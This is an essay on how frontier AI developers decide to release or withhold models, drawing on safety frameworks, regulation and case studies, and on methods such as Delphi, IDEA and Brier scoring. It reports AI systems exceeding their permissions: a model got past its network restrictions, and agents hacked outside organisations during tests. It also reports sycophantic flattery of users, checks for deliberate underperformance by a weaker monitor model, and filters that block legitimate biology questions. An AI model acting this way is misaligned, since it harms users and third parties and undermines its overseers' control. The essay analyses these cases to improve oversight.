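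However, OpenAI gives this as an example of what it has done "out of an abundance of caution", without promising to do it again. The Preparedness Framework contains no general rule requiring it. If the Safety Advisory Group is unsure, it can ask for a deeper study, but the framework doesn't specify what happens if that study is also inconclusive. Some narrower provisions favour caution. Evaluators must treat the best performance they can get from a model as the least it can do. If they suspect the model is underperforming on purpose, they must either overcome the problem or assume a conservative upper estimate of its ability.

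Anthropic applied the cautious default in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Version 3 depends less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an argument about the overall level of risk, so the people writing the Risk Report have to decide how much weight to give their doubts. DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. That margin partly serves the same purpose as a cautious default, but the wording leaves open what the company must do if evaluators can't tell whether a model has reached that critical level.

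No company has openly adopted the permissive default, but it can still govern a risk that nobody measures. OpenAI sets capability thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that evaluators can measure the capability. In 2025 the company set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It put nuclear and radiological threats, and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, on a list for further research. A danger on that list can still affect a decision, for instance by requiring stronger safeguards in another category, but it has no threshold of its own that would stop a release. The rules therefore require the least proof for the least understood dangers. There may be good reasons for this, since a threshold that nobody can measure is hard to enforce.

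The cautious default also requires more of a company as models improve. A model that might have High capability needs more safeguards before release, which a company can usually provide. For a model that might have Critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" under the 2025 framework until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the rewriting was under way. By November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company was supplying a small group of vetted customers with a model it rated Critical. The 2025 framework contains no Critical standard, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the safeguards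 were good enough.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required it to pause if a model needed safeguards that the company did not have. Version 3 removed that requirement. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It also said that when a model came close to a threshold, evaluations could not clearly show whether the model had crossed it. Some of the strongest safeguards, especially against theft by governments, seemed beyond what any company could do alone. So Anthropic divided the policy into what it would do regardless of others and what it thought the whole industry should do.

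Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *TIME* he was worried that replacing fixed thresholds could let danger increase gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. Another objection is that every developer can make Anthropic's argument about its own competitors. If all of them accept it, none will stop, even if each would prefer that everyone did.

Anthropic's argument is strongest where its competitors are less careful and would continue. A biologist or a security researcher has no special skill in predicting whether they would. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that releasing the model is better than holding it back, not that the model is safe. A Risk Report that does not separate those two conclusions would make it hard for a reader to tell how dangerous the company believes its model to be.

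Developers can still pause without having promised to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past its network restrictions on September 20. In both cases the company chose when to stop and when to start again.

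### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI published the guidelines in which it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It argues there that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. It doesn't expect this documentation to be as rigorous as that for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

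The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. A developer could follow all of them and still have no argument for releasing the resulting model. However, many of the measures would provide better evidence for a later release decision. Developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, set levels of recognition that block further progress, keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter, and run a monitoring system that can pause training automatically.

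thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, summarises the operational side. Staff would hold a premortem, the exercise that Kahneman and Klein both recommend, and record their dissents. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would give approval, and the document would have to account for the remaining risk. If each of those three can refuse, a training run would have more people able to stop it than a release has under the Preparedness Framework. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff. He thinks that full adoption would put OpenAI miles ahead of current practice, but that even then the result would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Part of his worry is the reliance on listing risks, which is also the weakness that Goemans and colleagues saw in their template.

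According to OpenAI's account of November 18, 2026, the company asks at each stage, from research to internal use to outside release, whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. During research, staff don't yet trust the model's alignment, so they train it without live internet access and confine it to isolated systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Once employees use the model, it may have access to their code and messages and to the company's infrastructure, and OpenAI depends more on alignment and monitoring.

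That order makes practical sense, because a model can't be useful while it is fully contained. But as the model gains access to more people and systems, the argument for its safety comes to depend on trustworthiness. Containment is comparatively easy to test, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Trustworthiness is much harder to test if a model can recognise the tests. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on judgement at the stage where a mistake would do the most damage.

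The account is also looser than the Preparedness Framework about who reviews releases. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every release in scope, but in November the company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be careless drafting in a public post, but an outsider can't tell whether the procedure has changed.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter burden of proof for the industry. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed capability limit. They favour setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step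 reasoning. Experts would therefore still have to judge when a model had reached a limit and whether its safeguards were adequate. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 requires a complete safety case. The EU code requires developers to justify their conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable, while SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose how they assess and manage those risks.

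The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they have done so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs it must set criteria in advance for acceptable risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds that the model meets the criteria. It must then send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, when that explanation would no longer hold, and how the company reached its decision.

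This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. But the developer chooses its own criteria, and the code doesn't require a hierarchy of claims or an answer to every known objection. A company could meet the requirement with a carefully written account of its experts' overall judgement. The justification can also go out of date. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and sooner if something has materially undermined the reasons for accepting the risks. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

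SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no maximum level of risk, and developers need not persuade anyone that a release is safe enough. They must, however, justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

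A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the company's promises some legal force, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague, because a missed numerical target is much easier to prove than a failure to minimise a risk "sufficiently".

TensorFeed observes that leading developers have responded to SB 53 by keeping two sets of rules, one voluntary and one written for the statute. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, two months before it dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Breaching the Preparedness Framework alone would therefore not obviously break the law.

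Courts may also help decide how far developers can rely on their own judgement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety.

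## What does the record of release decisions show?

Since 2019, developers have used the discretion the rules leave them to release, restrict, delay and occasionally withdraw models. The evidence was incomplete every time, so each decision rested partly on judgement. Few of these judgements have been clearly tested, because most of the decisions had no consequences visible outside the company.

### GPT-2, released in stages

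OpenAI made one of the first such decisions in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing fluently for several paragraphs. The company published the weights of a small version but held back the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use that model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It had samples of the model's writing and plausible stories about misuse, but no evidence of how much misuse would occur. It also had no capability threshold, since no developer had yet written one.

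Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger and larger versions, ending with the full model in November 2019. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had never claimed that misuse was certain, and a small chance of serious harm can justify a nine-month delay even if the harm never comes. Some critics nevertheless took the episode as proof that the alarm had been overblown.

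The stages let OpenAI look for misuse of one version before it published the next. This works only if the danger grows gradually, since people can't discover an ability that appears only in a large model by using a small one. OpenAI also could not withdraw a model's weights once it had published them.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented decision concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had been updating the model's personality and helpfulness every few months. In April 2025 it released a version that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains unusually frankly how the company came to release the update.

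Staff had checked the update in four ways. They ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of how the model behaved in conversation. They ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experts who knew the company's guidelines for model behaviour spent time talking to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and measured, for example, how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

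The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

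OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good measurements because a few experts felt uneasy. It launched the update, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the launch "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

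The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had added a training reward for this update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It then used the same kind of click to help judge the result. A model trained to please people will probably please them in an A/B test, whether or not that is good for them. OpenAI also believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

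Bayes' rule shows how badly this could mislead. Suppose that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. Suppose also that a sound update does well in the A/B test 60 per cent of the time and a sycophantic one 90 per cent, and that testers feel uneasy about 10 per cent of sound updates and 50 per cent of sycophantic ones. If the testers are uneasy and the users are happy, the odds of sycophancy are

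1/9 × (0.5 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.83

which is a probability of about 45 per cent. The testers' unease would have made it 36 per cent without the A/B test, so the good result made sycophancy more likely. The figures are invented, but the direction doesn't depend on them. If flattery improves a score, a high score can't be evidence against flattery.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is broadly right, but no formula required OpenAI to do this. People at the company considered two conflicting kinds of evidence and decided which to believe. That decision was also a holistic judgement, and it was wrong, whereas the testers, who had talked to the model, were closer to the truth.

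The testers' description of the update as "slightly off" was too vague to show a manager what to fix, and they may have felt the same about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. A few days would probably have been enough to find out what was bothering them. They could have collected the conversations that felt wrong and looked for something in common, and other staff could then have written a quick test for it. The delay would have done OpenAI little harm, since nothing about the update was urgent.

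OpenAI changed its process along these lines, promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, based on qualitative signals if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers who give feedback. The first promise matters most for future problems, because the sycophancy tests won't detect other kinds of problem.

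The episode was also easy to learn from. The fault showed within days, and OpenAI could roll back the update because the model ran on its own servers. If the update had instead made it slightly easier for a few people to plan an attack, users' thumbs-up ratings would have been just as good, and nobody would have noticed the problem that quickly.

### Precautionary classifications in 2025

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards under the cautious default, out of concern that it could help people with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. In a trial described in the model's system card, participants who used the model to plan how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. This was worrying, but it didn't establish that the model would seriously help real attackers, who would also need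 materials and laboratory skill.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

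In both cases the company's experts only had to recognise that they couldn't show the model was safe, which is much easier to judge correctly than whether it was dangerous. That leaves a second judgement, whether the extra safeguards are good enough, which the cautious classification doesn't settle.

Precautions can also block legitimate use. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. In the reply, which thezvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's biology filters block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. He defended the filters by citing concerning trial results and possible attempts at bioweapons misuse that Anthropic had detected and blocked. If he is right, the danger was real by 2026. This gives some support for having built the safeguards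 early, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 needed them in May 2025.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on its usual tests to tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. It was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.6 under its third level of protection, ASL-3. The threshold for the next level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher working remotely, and Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests meant to rule that out. One of these tests measures how much faster a model can make a piece of code run. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on it with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

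Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. None thought it could. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's conclusion, and therefore its view that there was very little risk of the model automating research, rested primarily on this survey.

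The respondents had some basis for their answer, because they had worked with both the model and junior researchers. According to SmarterX's summary, they also said that the model could handle days of work by itself but not yet a week-long task, and that it had made them between 30 and 700 per cent more productive, with an average of 152 per cent. If they overestimated AI's help, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, they were inclined to think too highly of the model, which makes their "no" more believable.

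Other biases could have pushed the opposite way. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who did not expect the model to be dangerous but called the evidence flimsy. He noted that only 11 of the 16 people surveyed had given a strong signal at first, and saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. Everyone in the survey worked for a company that wanted to release the model. People may also be slow to accept that a machine can do a colleague's job.

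Sixteen people is also a small sample. If Anthropic had picked them at random from a large research staff, the method used earlier for failure-free tests would give (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, where p is the upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, on the share of staff who disagreed. That limit is about 17 per cent, or one in six. A bigger survey would narrow the range, but it would still measure only what staff believed.

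Anthropic also checked whether its models had deliberately done badly in tests of dangerous capabilities. Staff randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained versions of Opus 4.6, the final version, and one trained only to be helpful. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, screened them for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, and a researcher followed up the suspicious ones by hand. thezvi thought releasing Opus 4.6 was the right decision but that the process behind it was breaking down. This check illustrates his worry because it depends on a weaker model detecting deliberate underperformance by a stronger one.

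Anthropic had also prepared a written argument about the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. It planned to publish this shortly after the launch, and outsiders therefore could not use it to object beforehand. By the autumn, the company was saying that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. This figure suggests that the threshold the 16 were asked about was not far off, but it doesn't show that they were wrong in February, because it concerns later models and a different measure.

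### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's next major decision concerned models whose hacking ability it did not doubt. According to Amodei's reply, it had models in its Mythos class in February 2026 but judged that its safeguards against cyber misuse were not yet strong enough for a general release. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. UA.News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that two months later Anthropic released Fable, a public version with additional safeguards.

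Because Anthropic restricted the release, it only had to judge whether a list of known organisations would use the model responsibly and keep it secure, which is easier than predicting what hundreds of millions of users would do. Amodei says that many companies strengthened their systems before such models became widely available, and that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead over competitors. Anthropic has an interest in describing the decision this way, but the launch dates confirm the delay.

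The restriction on who could receive the model didn't cover damage it might do during testing, before anyone received it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations.

The government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, the month of its release, overruling the company's judgement that the model's safeguards were good enough for the public. The suspension doesn't show who was right about the safeguards. Officials may know about threats that a company doesn't, but they may also know much less about the model. Amodei could hardly object to the principle, since he had published an essay that same month arguing that the government should have the power to block releases.

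Anthropic kept the two-tier arrangement. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to verified organisations. The dangerous abilities are still in the model, so the public release depends heavily on the judgement that the safeguards will hold.

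### GPT-6 Astra and its cancelled successor

OpenAI chose a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it released the model publicly with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. Ordinary users who ask for these get refusals, while a small group of vetted testers gets fuller access. OpenAI was under some pressure to be strict because its own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

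OpenAI's framework had no Critical standard, so its leaders had to judge what safeguards would be sufficient. Red teams could help by attacking the model's refusals, a kind of test that gives experts good feedback. But refusing users who ask for help with hacking doesn't prevent the model from hacking on its own initiative during another task.

That second problem led OpenAI to cancel the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. The release had been planned for October. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns voiced by the company's researchers, and adds that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

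In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update despite its testers' vague worry about it. In September 2026, it gave up the launch of a flagship model when its researchers had a more specific worry. OpenAI may have learned to take expert unease more seriously, but either of two other differences could explain the change. The researchers in 2026 could point to what the model had done, and after the Hugging Face incident a mistake would have done the company much more harm.

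TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives November 17 as the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after OpenAI cancelled 6.1. The date doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the behaviour in that time, in which case the cancellation worked as it should, or mainly became more comfortable with the risk, in which case the cancellation was only a delay.

### Anthropic's hold in November 2026

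On November 30, Amodei announced several kinds of delay, which headlines tended to merge. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on two that concern deployment. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen conversations for signs of dangerous use. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

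The six-week delay applies to the next model's initial training, which was postponed from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei set no fixed period for the hold on releases, which lasts until the classifiers are good enough.

The hold is a clear example of experts refusing to approve a release because a specific part of the argument is weak. Anthropic said that its classifiers fell short of what more capable models require, not that the new models were dangerous in themselves. The standard for classifiers is hard for others to check. A company can make a classifier catch more misuse by letting it block more innocent requests, so whether the classifier is good enough depends on how many errors of each kind the company will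 accept. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2, released three weeks before the announcement, triggered about 55 per cent fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. This could mean that the classifier had become more accurate or that Anthropic had made it more lenient.

According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), whether humans lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will "hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic has held models back at least twice, with Mythos and with the November models. But it has kept selling new models throughout (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

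The announcement didn't obviously hurt the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, less than two weeks after they began trading. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, so the rise isn't evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These reassignments are harder to dismiss as publicity than a date is, since those people would otherwise have been building models.

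### The decisions compared

In every case in the table except the suspension of Fable 5, the developer made the decision itself.

| Decision | What was known | What was missing | Action | What came to light later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fluent writing, plausible misuse | Evidence of actual misuse | Published in stages over nine months | No strong evidence of misuse by the last stage |
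| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good tests, happy users, uneasy testers | A test for sycophancy | Launched | Sycophancy within days, and a rollback |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | People planned better with the model | Proof of serious help to real attackers | Released with stricter safeguards | Anthropic reports blocking possible bioweapons misuse of its models |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Growing ability in biology | Definitive evidence of High capability | Released with High safeguards | Nothing that settles the classification |
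| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Most autonomy tests saturated, 0 of 16 staff expected a replacement researcher | A harder test | Released under ASL-3 | Claude "led" 26% of AI development tasks by autumn |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Advanced hacking ability | Safeguards fit for general release | Restricted to selected partners | A public version followed in June |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Additional safeguards in place | The government's agreement | Released, then suspended | Fable 5.2 on general release in November |
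| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical cyber capability | A finished standard for Critical models | Released with cyber abilities restricted | OpenAI cancelled the next version |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | Confidence that it would stay within its permissions | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
| Anthropic's hold, November 2026 | Classifiers below the company's standard | Better classifiers | General releases paused | Still in force when announced on November 30 |

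### Mistaken or overruled

The GPT-4o launch is the only one of these releases that the developer admits was a mistake. Testers sensed a real problem, but the people who decided to launch overruled them and gave too little weight to their concerns. The experts closest to the model did better than the measurements, so the episode was not a failure of expert judgement in general.

If a company's experts fail to notice a problem, it needs better tests or experts with different experience. If they notice and management goes ahead anyway, more expertise won't help unless someone who has doubts can delay the launch. OpenAI's account suggests that both happened, since its testers could not name the fault and its managers did not wait for them to do so.

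Whether a judgement was overruled doesn't show whether it was right. The government overruled Anthropic on Fable 5, but nothing in the suspension shows that the model was unsafe. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra prevailed, but that doesn't prove a release would have gone badly. In the remaining decisions, experts and management didn't clash publicly, and no outcome shows either to be wrong. Opus 4.6 comes closest to a pure test of expert judgement, because the experts' opinion largely settled whether the model could replace a junior researcher. That answer is also one of the hardest to check, since nobody tried the replacement for three months.

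### Why outcomes settle so little

A single release without a disaster is very weak evidence of good judgement, since even 20 would barely distinguish a careful expert from a careless one. Some good outcomes are informative, though. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use. It is reasonable to use evidence from public use to assess a model now, but that evidence can't justify the original decision to release it, because Anthropic didn't have it at the time.

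Withholding a model leaves even less evidence of whether the decision was right. Nobody will know what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done with millions of users, or how many attacks would have followed a general release of Mythos in February. If OpenAI's researchers were too cautious, customers went without a product they could have had, and no incident will reveal the error. People can therefore sometimes discover that a release was a mistake, but almost never that a refusal was. An expert who wanted to protect her reputation would refuse too often, unless her employer's interest in selling the model pushed her towards release.

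A restricted release gives partial evidence, since it produces outcomes only for the people who have access. Anthropic could learn from its Mythos partners how well the model found flaws and whether the partners' security held, but not how criminals would use the model, because it had chosen the partners partly to exclude criminals.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, which decide what to publish and when. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Companies also choose how to interpret what they disclose. Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that its own hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the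 Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi, raises the same problem with risk reports, which are informative only as long as their writers keep to the spirit of the exercise.

Delays are especially hard to verify. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training or will see training begin. But Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a business risk. Tech Trenches thinks this is a reason to believe that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement to investors carries legal penalties. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have reached a natural gap between two rounds of training. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. That may be true of an outright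 lie, but a company that relabels a gap it had already planned wouldn't need to lie to many people.

Selective disclosure could distort even the lesson of GPT-4o, because OpenAI explained that decision after users had seen the results. Suppose its testers had felt uneasy about eight updates over the years, the company launched all eight, and only this one went wrong. Someone who read only the published account would think the testers' unease was a reliable warning, when it had been right one time in eight. That rate might still justify a few days' delay, but OpenAI would have to count the other seven updates to calculate it.

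## How can a judgement be recorded so that it can be shown wrong?

OpenAI can work out how often its testers' unease or confidence is justified only if someone writes it down each time, before anyone knows how the update will turn out. "The model is safe enough" is compatible with almost anything that happens after a release, short of a disaster. "There is a 5 per cent chance that someone will get past the biology safeguards within 30 days" is much easier to check. One bypass wouldn't refute it, but a few dozen such forecasts would show whether events the expert gives a 5 per cent chance happen about 5 per cent of the time.

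Most of the methods for doing this come from engineering, ecology and forecasting, and some are more than fifty years old.

### Private estimates before discussion

A release team would first have each expert write down an estimate alone, because people in meetings tend to move towards the view of whoever speaks first or is most senior.

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method to prevent this. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, which they answer anonymously. The coordinator sends back a summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator uses a statistic such as the median as the group's answer, so the experts don't need to reach agreement.

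In 1968 RAND tested the Delphi method on UCLA students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-type questions. Face-to-face discussion usually made a group's estimates less accurate. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed later experiments. Delphi groups did better than simple averages of separate opinions in 12 studies, worse in 2, and tied in 2. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies, worse in 1, and tied in 2. There was no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures, so a team probably needn't worry much about which one it picks.

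Even in an anonymous Delphi exercise, an expert who sees the group's median may move towards it just because it is the median. *Delphi Critique*, a summary of objections to the method, argues that group suggestion can be mistaken for real consensus and that vague questions produce ambiguous results.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) deals with the vagueness by adding a discussion between two private rounds. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps. Each expert studies the question and answers it privately. A facilitator shows the group how the answers compare, and the experts question one another's evidence and resolve differences in how they read the question. They answer again in private, and the facilitator combines the second answers mathematically. On a release panel, two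 experts who gave 2 per cent and 40 per cent might discover that one was counting only bypasses that yield detailed help with a weapon, while the other was counting any bypass.

IDEA also asks experts for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best estimate, and finally for how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. People asked in this order are less overconfident than people asked directly for, say, a 90 per cent range.

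Hemming and her colleagues tested the protocol on 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups. The participants predicted 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish at one reef and the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. This is good evidence for the procedure, but only on questions whose answers monitoring programmes were about to provide, which are similar to predicting a model's score on next month's test but not to predicting a catastrophe.

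The facilitator should combine the experts' answers by averaging their probability distributions, not the limits of their ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their limits gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both think very unlikely, while averaging their distributions preserves both original ranges. In a real exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200. Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that the errors in single-number forecasts can be so large that their average may not converge as more are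 added. A panel should therefore record each expert's range as well as their best guess.

### Reasons, counter-evidence and dissent

A later reader can't tell from a number alone where an expert's thinking went wrong. In the version of IDEA that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes, the experts write a reason for each of their first estimates, and they focus their discussion on the points where they disagree most.

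A release team could also ask each expert for the strongest evidence against her conclusion and for a result that would change her mind. If this had been required before the GPT-4o launch, a manager who favoured launching would have had to explain in writing why the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, and a colleague could have challenged the explanation.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains that IDEA doesn't require members to reach a consensus, so some experts may still disagree after the discussion. Combining their answers can hide a dissent. If five experts put the chance of a serious incident at 1 per cent and a sixth puts it at 30, the average is about 6 per cent and the median is 1. A chief executive who sees only one of those figures won't learn that a member of the panel put the chance at 30 per cent. The record needs to include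 all six estimates, the sixth expert's reasons and the others' reply to her.

A dissent is most useful when it includes a prediction, such as "I expect the model to exceed its permissions at least once in the first two weeks of internal use", which the company can check after two weeks. A statement like "I am not comfortable with this release" may be true and important, but nobody can score it. A dissenter who is worried about her career can write under a code name, as the participants in the reef study did, and the facilitator can still track how often she is right.

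### Scoring predictions

A prediction can be scored only if it has an event, a deadline and an agreed way of telling whether the event happened. If the event is a "serious safeguard bypass", the team would have to specify how much dangerous help a user must get for a bypass to count as serious, and name someone other than the forecaster to decide whether a reported case qualifies.

The usual score for such predictions is the Brier score. It is the average of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Say that an expert gives a 5 per cent chance of a serious bypass within 30 days for each of 20 releases, and that four of the releases have one. Her score is

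(16 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²) / 20 = 0.1825

Someone who had said 20 per cent every time would have scored

(16 × 0.20² + 4 × 0.80²) / 20 = 0.16

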